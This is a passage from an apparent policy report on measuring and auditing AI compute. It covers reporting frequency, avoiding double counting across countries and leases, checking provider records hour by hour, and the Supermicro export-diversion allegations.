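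A cumulative total per run fits a training threshold best, since it doesn't matter when the compute was used. The rule has to say what happens when a developer pauses a run. If a run counted as finished after 30 idle days, a developer could wait 31 days and resume training with the total reset to zero. Counting every job that continues from a saved copy of the same model would be safer. Usually only the developer knows which jobs these are, so it should report the cumulative total, and the provider's rolling total can serve as a check.

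### Fiscal years and unusual months

Companies' fiscal quarters often don't match calendar quarters. In late 2025, for example, Nvidia closed a fiscal quarter on 26 October, and Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, closed one on 2 November. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts fiscal-quarter figures to calendar quarters by assuming that a company sells chips at a constant rate within each reporting period. If sales grow smoothly by a factor of 2.5 a year and the two sets of quarters are a month apart, the error is less than 1 per cent. It can be much larger when sales jump, for example after a new chip launches.

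The end of the series is easier to misread. When Epoch AI produced its estimates in January 2026, its Nvidia data covered only 26 days of the previous calendar quarter. The table lists about 180,000 Nvidia B300 chips for that quarter and 541,000 for the one before. Epoch AI marked the figure as incomplete, but a reader who overlooked the label would think sales had fallen by two-thirds.

Providers can avoid this problem when they report usage, because their allocation logs record when each job started and ended. They can report by calendar month in a single time zone, whatever their fiscal year. Officials can then combine the monthly figures into quarters, rolling totals or approximate fiscal years, which they could not do with a single yearly figure.

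Asking for one sample month a year and multiplying by twelve would save a government work but could misstate the annual total. If compute use grew smoothly by a factor of 2.5 over the year, the estimate would be 37 per cent too low using January and 47 per cent too high using December. A power failure or one very large training run could distort it further. Even a whole quarter may be unusual. Epoch AI sees some evidence that chip sales have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

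### Late reports and revisions

The filing deadline makes reported figures older. The EU's data-centre energy reports are due in mid-May for the previous calendar year. If compute reports followed the same timetable, the latest reported year-end stock would be 16 and a half months old just before the next filing. If the stock were growing 2.5-fold a year, that figure would understate the current stock by 72 per cent.

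A shorter deadline gives providers less time to find errors. They may still be correcting bills for failed jobs, or working out which of their own teams used a group of chips. A sensible compromise is to require a provisional report within 30 days, corrections with the next report, and a final version after a yearly audit. However, a provider that discovers a customer has passed a threshold should tell the government within days, not wait for the next report. If a provider files late, the agency can temporarily estimate its figure, but should not repeat the last one, because after a quarter it would be about 20 per cent too low.

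The agency should keep every version of a figure, with its date and the reason for each change. Epoch AI does part of this informally. When it estimated the power that AI chips need, it extrapolated some chip sales for late 2025 from earlier growth and warned that the totals might change as complete data arrived. Old versions also show whether errors tend to go one way. If a provider's corrections almost always raise its figures, its first reports probably leave something out.

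Officials should treat a change of method differently from a correction. If they adopt a new default utilisation, they should also recalculate earlier years. Otherwise, raising the default from 30 to 40 per cent would make compute use appear to grow by a third.

### How often to report

The table assumes ten providers, a 30-day deadline and 2.5-fold yearly growth. The closing stock figure is one month old when the provider files it and gets older until the next report.

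| Frequency | Age of the latest closing stock | Understatement | Filings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1–2 months | 7–14% | 120 |
| Quarterly | 1–4 months | 7–26% | 40 |
| Half-yearly | 1–7 months | 7–41% | 20 |
| Yearly | 1–13 months | 7–63% | 10 |

When only a few companies report, the filing costs are modest. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the US energy agency expects its proposed yearly survey to take 1,400 respondents a total of 12,200 hours and cost them $1.16 million, or about 8.7 hours and $830 per respondent. If a compute report took ten times as long, monthly reports from ten providers would cost about $1 million a year. The agency's figures are forecasts, and they may not be a good guide to the cost of setting up a new reporting system for compute.

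There may be too few officials to check the reports, in which case more frequent reporting would help little. Avellar and Grunewald describe the Commerce bureau as short of money and reliant on outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million requested for its 2027 budget would fully solve the problem.

The best frequency also depends on what the government wants to know:

- **Training runs.** Even monthly reports are too slow, because 100,000 accelerators can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. Developers should give notice before a large run, and providers should do so when a customer's rolling total passes the threshold. Quarterly reports can then show whether any notices were missing.
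- **Export controls.** Officials need a recent list of chips at each site, so a short monthly inventory is worth the cost. An inspector with a six-month-old list could find that it omits more than a third of a site's capacity.
- **National statistics.** Yearly flows and year-end stocks are enough for long-term trends. Quarterly figures would reveal a slowdown sooner.
- **International agreements.** Monthly stocks would give inspectors a baseline, but a state could complete a forbidden run between two reports. At a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and 40 per cent utilisation, 50,000 undeclared accelerators would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in less than six days. An agreement would also need inspections or continuous monitoring.

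For a government with several of these aims, the best basic arrangement is probably a quarterly report from each large provider with monthly figures. It would include accelerator-hours by chip type, the stock at the end of each month, and the dates on which chips came online or left service. Avellar and Grunewald propose reports twice a year, but for ten providers that would save only 20 filings a year and increase the understatement from 26 to 41 per cent. Small providers could file once a year, giving their stock on 31 December so that officials can add it to the large providers' figures for the same date.

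## Adding national reports into a global total

Even if every country collected the same figures for the same dates, adding them up could give the wrong world total, because several countries could count the same accelerator. For example, a Japanese company might own an accelerator in Malaysia that is part of a Singaporean provider's cloud and runs jobs for an Indian customer. Each of the four governments would have a reason to count it.

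Large providers already have overlaps of this kind. In September 2025 Nebius, a provider based in Amsterdam, announced a contract worth $17.4 billion to supply Microsoft with GPU capacity through 2031 from a data centre in New Jersey. A Dutch count of the chips Nebius owns would include this capacity, and so would an American count of the capacity available to Microsoft.

### Four ways to assign a chip to a country

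| Basis | What a country's total includes | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Accelerators inside its borders | Inspections, export controls, planning electricity supply |
| Owner | Accelerators that its companies own anywhere | Measuring how concentrated ownership is |
| Provider | Accelerators that its companies run for customers or their own teams, including leased ones | Knowing which government can order a provider to keep records or cut off a customer |
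| Customer | Accelerators allocated to its companies anywhere | Finding large training runs, tracking access from abroad |

"Its companies" also needs a definition. The simplest is to assign each company to the country where its ultimate parent is headquartered, a test the American remote-access rule also uses. Otherwise a US company could have its chips counted as Irish by registering them to a subsidiary in Dublin.

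An international cap on hardware would probably count chips by location, because inspectors can visit a building. But a country could stay under that cap by renting compute abroad, so inspectors would also need a total by customer. The counting method also affects China's share. Epoch AI's figure of just over 5 per cent counts chips by owner, and only a total by customer would add the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

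Suppose the world has three countries, X, Y and Z, and two providers, A and B. Provider A is based in X and owns 100 units of installed compute. It uses 60 units in X to serve customers there and leases the other 40, located in Z, to provider B. Provider B is based in Y, where it owns 60 units. It rents out all 100 units it controls, half to customers in Y and half to customers in X.

| Basis | X | Y | Z | World |
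|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 60 | 60 | 40 | 160 |
| Owner | 100 | 60 | 0 | 160 |
| Provider | 60 | 100 | 0 | 160 |
| Customer | 110 | 50 | 0 | 160 |

Every row adds up to 160, yet Z has either a quarter of the world's compute or none. (The customer row matches the others only because no chips are idle. An unallocated chip has no customer, so this basis measures provisioned compute.)

The global total can be wrong when countries choose different rows. If X reports as owner, Y as provider and Z by location, the sum is 240, when the true total is 160. If X reports by location while Y and Z report as owners, the sum is 120, because no country counts the 40 units in Z.

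### Leases between providers

The same error can occur between two companies in one country. If A reports the 100 units it owns and B reports the 100 it offers, the total is 200 instead of 160 because 40 units are counted twice. A government could prevent this in at least three ways.

| Rule | A reports | B reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned capacity only | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Leases listed separately | Owns 100, leases out 40 | Owns 60, leases in 40 | 160 |
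| One reporter per chip, here the company that offers it to users | 60 | 100 | 160 |

Reporting owned capacity is easiest, but officials would not learn that B controls 40 units more than it owns. The legal owner may also be a bank or investment fund that bought the chips and leased them to a provider. Such an owner runs no data centres, so a rule written for compute providers might not apply to it.

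Requiring only one company to report each chip avoids that problem if it is the company running the chip. But A and B might each believe the other is responsible. The 40 units would then be missing from the total, and an official couldn't tell from either report.

Listing leases separately takes more work, but it lets officials calculate the total from either what companies own or what they offer, and compare the two sides of each lease. If A lists 40 units leased to B and B lists 30 leased from A, one of them has made a mistake. If A files no report, B's report still includes the units it leases from A, which a count of owned capacity would miss. This method is probably the best of the three for large providers, which have few enough big leases to name each one.

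### How central banks count currency trades once

The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation that serves central banks, faces a similar problem every three years when it measures the world's currency trading. Large dealers report their trades to authorities in their own countries, so when two of them trade with each other, both report the deal. The dealers therefore state separately how much they traded with other reporting dealers, at home and abroad, and the Bank subtracts half of that amount.

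It does this in two steps. The first removes double counting between dealers in the same country, which gives the national figures. The second removes it between dealers in different countries, which gives the world total. The *2025 Triennial Central Bank Survey* contains enough detail to reconstruct the effect of each step on average daily turnover in April 2025:

| Stage | Daily turnover |
|---|---|
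| Everything the dealers reported | About $13.97 trillion |
| After halving trades between dealers in the same country | $12.57 trillion |
| After halving cross-border trades between dealers | $9.60 trillion |

The national figures add up to 31 per cent more than the world total, even though each is correct for its own country.

Subtracting half of the marked amount also works for leased compute. If providers A and B each report 100 units and mark 40 of them as leased to or from another reporting provider, the sum is 200, of which 80 are marked. Subtracting half of those 80 leaves 160. This also works for chains of leases. If B leases the 40 units on to a third provider, C, the three report 240 units in total. A and C each mark 40 and B marks 80, 40 for each of its two leases, so the marked amounts total 160. Subtracting half of that total leaves 160 units, as before.

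The method fails if one side of the lease does not report. Suppose B is exempt, but A marks the lease anyway. A's count then falls from 100 units to 80, although A owns all 100. The Bank associates a problem it calls "overnetting" with its surveys before 2013, when countries did not all have to report the same currencies. The Bank supplies a list of participants to help dealers mark the right trades. A compute survey would need a similar list, and officials would have to send it out before the reference date.

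Everyone in the survey also uses the same dates. Dealers report a flow, their trades during April, and a stock, the contracts outstanding at the end of June. If one country reported its accelerators at the end of March and another at the end of December, the total would combine counts taken nine months apart in a growing market. But the survey's three-year interval would be far too long for compute, because at 2.5-fold yearly growth, capacity would increase almost 16-fold between surveys.

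#### Location and nationality

The Bank counts a currency trade where the sales desk is, even when the dealer books it elsewhere. Britain's 38 per cent share therefore includes trades by the London desks of foreign banks.

The Bank for International Settlements compiles two sets of figures on international lending. Its "locational" statistics classify banks by residence, and its "consolidated" statistics classify them by nationality (Bank for International Settlements 2024). A Japanese bank's London branch therefore counts as part of Britain in the locational statistics, as the Bank's reporting guidelines (2019) describe, and as Japanese in the consolidated statistics. A government that wants compute figures on both bases could likewise publish them side by side, as long as nobody adds them together.

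Figures by nationality can change without any physical change. The Bank warns that a bank's change of nationality can cause a break in a data series. In the invented world, if A moved its headquarters to Y, X's owner total would drop from 100 to zero and Y's would rise to 160, even though every chip stayed in the same building. The statisticians should flag such a move so that readers don't mistake it for new construction.

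Transactions inside a company could also be counted twice. According to an older guide from the Bank, the locational figures include bank offices' positions with their own affiliates. If an American provider's subsidiary in Malaysia leased chips to its parent, both might report the lease. A report for the whole group would leave it out, because the group cannot lease chips to itself.

### Why chemical trade declarations rarely match

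Checking reports by comparing the two sides of a transaction has a discouraging record under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members must declare each year how much of certain chemicals they exported to and imported from every other member. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, then compares the declarations.

The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) describes two kinds of mismatch, or "transfer discrepancy". In the first, one country declares an export above the treaty's declaration threshold, but the other declares no import. In the second, both countries declare the trade, but their amounts differ by more than the threshold. The 2019 figures come from the Stimson Center, and the later ones from OPCW (2023) and OPCW (2025).

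| Year of trade | Transfers above the threshold | Mismatched | Share | Countries involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2021 | 831 | 618 | 74% | 94 |
| 2023 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

Few of these cases need involve anything sinister. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) attributes many of them to ordinary mistakes and differences in national rules. Most of its causes have a plausible equivalent in a compute lease:

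| Cause in chemical trade | What could happen with leased compute |
|---|---|
| Confusing tonnes with kilograms, or a decimal point with a thousands separator | One provider counts eight-chip servers and the other counts chips |
| Declaring one chemical as another | One provider lists H200s as H100s |
| Weighing a whole mixture instead of the controlled chemical in it | One provider includes ordinary processors in the lease |
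| Shipping in December and receiving in January | One provider counts from the signing date and the other from the day the chips can run jobs |
| Naming a transit country as the destination | One provider names a reseller instead of the final lessee |
| Applying different national thresholds | Only one of the two providers has to report |

A December shipment can cause two mismatches, because the exporter declares it in one year and the importer in the next. With over 500 mismatches a year, inspectors would struggle to pick out one caused by a diversion.

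The two sides' reports match much more often for the treaty's most dangerous chemicals. Countries also notify the OPCW of each of these transfers in advance. The OPCW reports that countries declared 29 of them for 2023, and that both sides had notified and declared 28. The comparison is not quite fair, since there are very few such transfers and governments watch them closely. Still, it suggests that two parties are more likely to agree on a single transaction than on a yearly total. According to the OPCW, members have also discussed a prototype "distributed ledger" for chemical transfers, which is a database that several parties share so that they can work from one record.

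Providers could do something similar without special technology. When they sign a large lease, they would agree on one record listing the chip models, the number of each, the site, and the start and end dates. Each provider would then cite the record's number in its own report.

### Where the comparison with compute fails

Researchers have proposed parts of these methods for compute. In a 2025 paper on "AI compute sovereignty", Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish the country where a cloud data centre stands from the nationality of its provider. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggests tracking chips through the supply chain so that nobody can build up a large undeclared stock. It is less clear whether anyone has proposed subtracting duplicate leases the way the Bank subtracts duplicate trades.

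The biggest difference is internal use. Two dealers both report a currency trade between them, and two providers would both report a lease, but only Google would report the compute it allocates to DeepMind. The currency survey separately lists trades within a dealer's own group, called "related-party" trades, at about $1.7 trillion a day or 18 per cent of the world total. Compute providers could list internal use separately too, but officials would still have no second report to compare it with.

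Chemicals also leave customs records when they cross a border. If an Indian company rents accelerators in Malaysia, nothing physical crosses a border, and the only records may be the contract, the invoices and the provider's logs. Units are also hard to convert. Banks convert every currency into dollars at published market rates, but providers have no agreed peak rates for chips. This is another reason for providers to report chips by model and leave the conversion to officials.

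The Bank can also rely on central banks, which have long collected data from the dealers in their countries. No international body has a comparable network for compute, and building one may take longer than agreeing on how to add up the national reports.

### Countries that do not report

A world total will be too low if some countries stay out, but how much it misses depends on the basis. In the invented world of 160 units, the remaining countries would report these totals:

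| Country that does not report | Location | Owner | Provider | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 60 | 100 | 50 |
| Y | 100 | 100 | 60 | 110 |
| Z | 120 | 160 | 160 | 160 |

Z's absence affects only the location total, because the chips in Z belong to A, a company from X. X can easily close that gap by requiring A to list its chips abroad by country. Y's absence does more harm, because B's own 60 units are in Y and no foreign company has to report them.

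Russia did not take part in the currency surveys of 2022 and 2025. The effect on the world total was probably small, because Russia had only 0.6 per cent of turnover in 2019, and dealers elsewhere still reported their trades with Russian banks. The survey misses only trades in which neither side is a reporting dealer. A compute survey without China would be much less complete. China accounts for about 10 per cent of the compute acquired since 2022, according to one estimate, and foreign providers have no record of what a Chinese company does with its own chips at home.

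The unreported share of compute can also change. Suppose a country with 10 per cent of the world's compute does not report, and its capacity grows fourfold in a year while everyone else's grows 2.5-fold. Its share rises to 15 per cent. If it then starts to report, the published total jumps by 18 per cent even if no new chips are installed. Statisticians can avoid a false surge by also publishing a series for a fixed group of countries. Companies might also put new data centres in countries that do not require reports.

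#### What chip sales can show

Chip sales can show the maximum size of the gap left by non-reporting countries, because those countries cannot have more chips than manufacturers produced minus those declared elsewhere. Suppose that reporting countries declared 14 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, after removing duplicates. Epoch AI's informal estimate was 16 million in operation worldwide, which would leave 2 million for non-reporting countries and for small companies exempt from reporting in the other countries.

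The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so modest errors in either can change it a lot. If the estimate of 16 million were off by up to 10 per cent, the remainder could be anywhere from 0.4 million to 3.6 million. Subtracting from the 20 million chips sold, instead of the 16 million in operation, would leave 6 million, but most of those would be waiting for installation in countries that do report.

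The comparison can also expose a mistake in the reports or the estimate. If we assume chips take two quarters to install instead of one, Epoch AI's estimate falls to 12 million, which is less than the hypothetical reporters declared. In that case, either the assumed installation time is wrong or officials have failed to remove some double counting.

Sales records usually identify the first buyer, but they cannot show which country has a smuggled chip. They are also less reliable for chips that a non-reporting country designs and sells at home. They put a limit only on estimates of installed capacity, not on estimates of compute used.

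### Different national thresholds

Countries that report may still set different thresholds for which companies they count. For example, two countries might each have 100,000 accelerators, divided in the same way. In each, one company has 60,000, four have 7,000 each and twelve have 1,000 each. If one country counts every company with at least 1,000 accelerators, it will report all 100,000. If the other counts only companies with at least 10,000, it will report 60,000 and seem to have 40 per cent less compute.

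A multinational company can fall below every country's reporting threshold. If each country exempted companies with fewer than 10,000 accelerators on its territory, a company with 6,000 in each of five countries would not have to report any of its 30,000.

Something similar happens with chemicals. In an example from the OPCW, a country declares exports of 1.2 tonnes while its partner declares imports of 2.6 tonnes. The exporting country has mistakenly applied the treaty's one-tonne threshold to each company instead of to the national total, so its declaration omits shipments by smaller traders.

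Countries could agree on one threshold for the figures they exchange and apply it to each company's worldwide capacity. A country that wants more detail could still set a lower threshold at home and list the additional companies separately. Each country should also estimate the capacity of its exempt companies and publish the coverage of its reports, as the EU required for trade statistics. In the example, the second country would then publish 60,000 reported accelerators and an estimate of about 40,000 more, so readers could see how similar the two markets are.

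## Auditing a report against the provider's own records

National and global totals are only as accurate as the reports they are based on. An auditor can test a report by checking whether the provider's underlying records account for every accelerator-hour in the period.

Avellar and Grunewald call their version of this a compute provisioning audit. Twice a year, the provider checks a report of each customer's FLOP against its bills and sends the report to the Commerce bureau or an accredited auditor. They rate the method "novel", because nobody uses it yet, and "relatively invasive", because outsiders need some access to the provider's systems. They rate its effectiveness "medium", meaning it gives real assurance but a sophisticated company could get round it. These ratings are their own judgement, and nobody has tested the method.

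In this proposal, the provider does all the work before submission, so the outside check begins only when the bureau or auditor reads the file. The check also starts from the allocation logs, so it would not reveal any accelerators the provider kept out of them. A more thorough audit would start with a list of the accelerators.

### Accounting for every hour

Suppose a provider has 50,000 accelerators in service throughout a 90-day quarter. Together they could supply 108 million accelerator-hours. An auditor might account for them as follows (all the numbers are invented):

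| Item | Accelerator-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 108 million | Inventory, delivery records, dates in service |
| Allocated to outside customers | 70 million | Allocation logs, invoices, payments |
| Allocated to the provider's own teams | 22 million | Allocation logs, internal accounts |
| Idle | 8 million | Scheduling records, power readings |
| Failed, under repair or in testing | 4 million | Fault reports, repair tickets |
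| Total explained | 104 million | |
| Residual | 4 million (3.7%) | None |

**Inventory.** The inventory should list each accelerator's serial number, location, and the dates it came online and left service. The auditor compares it with delivery records. American export filings have the same weakness as the monthly reports under the remote-access rule, because they count deliveries rather than what is on site. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the general record-keeping rules for exporters don't cover inventory logs either. Heim and colleagues suggest a chip registry, to which companies would have to report every sale or transfer of a leading chip. That would give the auditor a list the provider had not written.

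**Allocation logs** show which accelerators each account had and for what period. The auditor checks that every machine in the logs is also in the inventory and that no machine was assigned to two customers at once. In the example, the logs cover 92 million hours, of which 70 million were for customers and 22 million for the provider's own teams.

**Billing.** The auditor matches the 70 million customer hours to invoices, and the invoices to payments received. Some mismatches have legitimate explanations. Providers sell some machines by the second or hour and reserve others for days or months, so a customer may pay for a reserved machine it never switches on. The provider may also have given away hours or refunded a failed job.

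Customers can hardly falsify billing data, but the provider runs the billing system and could change the data. An auditor should therefore give more weight to bank records than to invoices, and write to a few customers to ask how many hours of compute they bought. Financial auditors do the same when they ask a company's debtors to confirm what they owe.

**Idle and failed chips.** A machine draws much more power when running a job than when idle, so power readings can support or contradict the idle row. In this example, the four million hours in the failed row equal about 1,850 accelerators out of service for the whole quarter. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which found that about 0.45 per cent of them needed replacing each year. At that rate, the provider would replace only about 56 accelerators in a quarter. Crashes, on-the-spot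 repairs and tests of new machines could account for many more hours, but the auditor should ask to see the tickets.

The provider's report should now show 92 million allocated hours, or about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 40 per cent utilisation. The auditor can recalculate the hours from the logs, but utilisation is harder to confirm. Ansari notes that the H100's counters are accessible through its firmware and that engineers designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. This is another reason for governments to collect hours and apply their own utilisation rates.

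### What could fit in the residual

Four million hours have no explanation. With the same peak rate and utilisation, they could hold about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Whether that is a lot depends on the rule. It is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for a single model, but the same hours are equivalent to about 1,850 accelerators working all quarter. If these were H100s, they would have more than twice the 12 million TPP in the American remote-access rule. The estimate could also be too low. If someone ran a hidden job in 8-bit numbers, on chips that handle them twice as fast, the residual could hold 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

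A larger provider can have a much smaller percentage of unexplained hours but much more unexplained compute. One million accelerators supply 2.16 billion accelerator-hours in 90 days. If the auditor can explain 99 per cent of them, the remaining 1 per cent could supply about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU threshold.

| Accelerators | What a 1% residual could hold | Residual big enough for 10²⁵ FLOP |
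|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 32% |
| 50,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.4% |
| 1 million | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.32% |
| 5 million | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.06% |

(The last row is roughly the size of Google's fleet, measured in H100-equivalents.)

Financial auditors usually set their tolerance as a percentage, commonly about 5 per cent of a company's pre-tax profit or up to 1 per cent of its revenue. They don't pursue errors that add up to less. This works because investors care about errors relative to the company's size. A percentage tolerance would also work for national statistics. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by 1 per cent in about four days, so an error of that size hardly matters in a national total.

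A tolerance that scales with the provider's size doesn't work for finding one large training run, because the run is the same size whoever hosts it. A government with that aim should set the tolerance in accelerator-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million accelerator-hours, so the tolerance would have to be lower than that for every provider.

This standard is demanding for the giant, which has a million accelerators and would have to explain all but about four and a half minutes of each chip's day. Few companies are likely to keep records that good, but the auditor can still rule out many uses by looking at where the unexplained hours are. If the 4 million hours in the first example consist of ten-minute gaps between jobs, scattered over 50,000 machines, training a large model in them would be very hard. If they all belong to 1,850 neighbouring machines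 on one fast network, the auditor should ask what those machines were doing.

The auditor should also add up the residuals across quarters, because a slow run can spread over several of them. Four residuals of this size total 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A residual of zero would not by itself rule out a hidden run, because the provider could record the machines it used as idle. The 8 million idle hours in the example are enough for 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An auditor who accepted those hours as idle without checking power readings would miss a run twice as large as any that could fit in the residual.

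### Sampling and surprise

Checking 50,000 serial numbers by hand every quarter is impractical, so auditors take samples. If 1 per cent of the accelerators on the list are missing, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The same sample size works for a fleet of a million, because the odds depend on the share that is missing. But 1 per cent of a million is 10,000 accelerators. For the same chance of detecting 1,000 missing accelerators, the auditor would need to check about 3,000.

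When sampling the logs, the auditor should pick accelerator-hours at random, rather than jobs, and trace each one to its job, customer, invoice and machine. Suppose the logs contain 100,000 jobs, one of which is a large training run under a false description. A random sample of 300 jobs would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. If the run used 10²⁵ FLOP, it would take up about 7.5 per cent of the 92 million allocated hours, so a random sample of only 100 hours would almost certainly include it. The auditor would still have to notice that the description was false, but could start by looking at every job above a certain size.

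An auditor can check whether the machines on the provider's list exist by looking for them in the data hall. To find machines that the provider left off the list, the auditor has to pick racks at random in the data hall and look for them in the inventory. Neither check reveals a building that the provider never mentioned. Finding one requires physical evidence, such as its power supply and satellite images.

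Avellar and Grunewald propose inspections that are scheduled or unannounced, depending on the risk and the company's track record. Before a visit, the company would send its inventory, a map of the racks, its receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. Inspectors would then check a random sample of serial numbers, photograph the machines, recording the time and location, and report any discrepancies. Requesting these documents would warn the company, so inspectors making an unannounced visit would have to rely on documents it had already filed.

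An auditor could also use surprise to check digital records, by choosing a few dates after the quarter has ended and asking for the raw logs within hours, which leaves little time to rewrite them. A stronger measure would require the provider to send the government a hash of its logs every day. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The hash would reveal nothing about customers, but the provider couldn't secretly edit last month's logs. The provider could still enter false information when the logs are first created.

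### Internal use

In the example, the provider's own teams used 22 million hours, enough for about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than five times what could fit in the residual, and this row has the weakest evidence.

When a provider bills a customer for compute, the customer keeps its own records and doesn't want to overpay. The provider's internal teams may pay nothing, and even when the provider charges their budgets, it keeps both sets of records. If it moved 7 million hours from "model training" to "ranking advertisements", no one outside the company would have a document that contradicts the change.

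An auditor can still compare the internal hours with records that the company keeps for other reasons. Project budgets, requests for capacity, and the charges between subsidiaries that tax authorities examine would all have to be consistent with those hours. The auditor could also interview engineers separately. The company could forge all this, but more people would have to take part, and any of them might talk. Heim and colleagues suggest a whistleblower scheme for this reason.

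They also see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, since both gain from faster progress. They count Microsoft and OpenAI as close partners, and Amazon and Anthropic too. An invoice between such partners is better evidence than an internal record but weaker evidence than an invoice between unrelated companies. They suggest that rules might eventually require providers to stay sufficiently independent of their customers or risk losing their operating licence or access to leading chips. Without such rules, auditors should probably check a much larger share of internal and partner hours than of ordinary customers' hours.

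### The Supermicro allegations

A criminal case in the US suggests how far people might go to deceive an inspector. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, an American server manufacturer, with conspiring to send AI servers to China illegally. The account that follows comes from the prosecution. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* states that the charges are only accusations and that the law presumes the defendants innocent. Supermicro is not a defendant, according to its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), and its chief executive has said that the individuals deceived the company too.

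Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the final user, but sent many of them on to China. When the manufacturer's compliance staff came to see the servers, the defendants allegedly showed them thousands of non-working replicas. The Justice Department says some of these stood in a rented warehouse for a company audit in August 2025, and again for a Commerce Department inspection. Before the second visit, surveillance cameras filmed one defendant and a broker allegedly loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the replicas and their boxes.

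NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises other parts of the indictment. The manufacturer's compliance team had put shipments on hold and started audits, but two defendants allegedly worked to lift the holds. One allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for its servers. Avellar and Grunewald add that, according to the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

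If the allegations are true, inspectors should not treat a serial number on a sticker as proof that a chip is there. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works, look for signs that someone has moved the labels, and check the identity of everyone present against a list sent in advance. They suggest that the best confirmation is to switch on a sample of machines and have each chip identify itself with the cryptographic key stored inside it, which a replica can't do.

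NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), a post by export-control practitioners, advises auditors to ask who supplied each document and what that person stood to gain. This advice applies to documents like the alleged leases, and an auditor who doubts a lease can also call the landlord.

Reconciling compute records would have made this kind of deception harder. Boxed servers do no work, so the inventory would have listed thousands of accelerators with no record of jobs, customers or power use. To pass the audit, someone would have had to invent those records or explain why a company had left such expensive machines in a warehouse. Reconciliation would be less useful against a provider that has real chips and wants to hide how they are used.

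### Who should do the audit?

Government inspectors have the most authority and no commercial interest in the result, but they are scarce. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) describes a Commerce Department audit which found that officials were not consistently checking where controlled exports to China ended up. American inspectors also need other governments to cooperate when a data centre is abroad. Reading a month of allocation logs takes different skills from inspecting servers in a warehouse, so the Commerce bureau would need to hire people whom the providers also want.

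In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Onni Aarne and Grunewald propose requiring importers of certain classes of exports to hire a private audit firm accredited by the Commerce bureau. The firm would be responsible for detecting diversion through on-site inspections and other methods, and the bureau would supervise it. This would allow many more inspections than the bureau could do itself, and firms would compete to find cheaper ways of doing them. No such accreditation system exists yet.

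The importer chooses and pays the auditor, so a firm that finds problems may lose the client to one that doesn't. Accreditation only helps if the bureau withdraws it from firms that miss problems. The risk is greater with an auditor that nobody accredits and that answers only to the provider. Such an audit can help an honest company find its own mistakes, but a government should treat it as part of the company's own report.

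Pollution auditing provides good evidence on this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

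All of this could apply to compute. Providers would pay into a fund, the government would assign the auditors, and its own inspectors would repeat a few audits each year. However, the assignments should not be purely random, because there are only a few large providers and the auditors will see their most sensitive records. A firm that audited Google one year might audit Microsoft the next. The government could rotate each firm among providers slowly and bar it from consulting for any of them.

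### What US law lets an auditor see

Checking a report against the provider's records requires each customer's identity, chip types and hours of use. US law probably protects this information much less than the content of customers' jobs. Lisa Lu explains why in *Compute Monitoring*, a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. No court has yet ruled on a compute-reporting law, so she bases her conclusions on cases about telephones, email and online storage.

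#### Usage records

In the main precedent, *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect the phone numbers a caller had dialled, because the caller had given them to the phone company, which recorded them for ordinary business purposes. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine, and Lu expects it to cover compute usage records too.

The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained 127 days of a man's phone location data without a warrant, and the Court ruled that the doctrine didn't cover that data, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing. A company's accelerator-hours reveal much less about anyone's private life. The case would matter more if a government asked for detailed logs of individual users.

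#### Customer content

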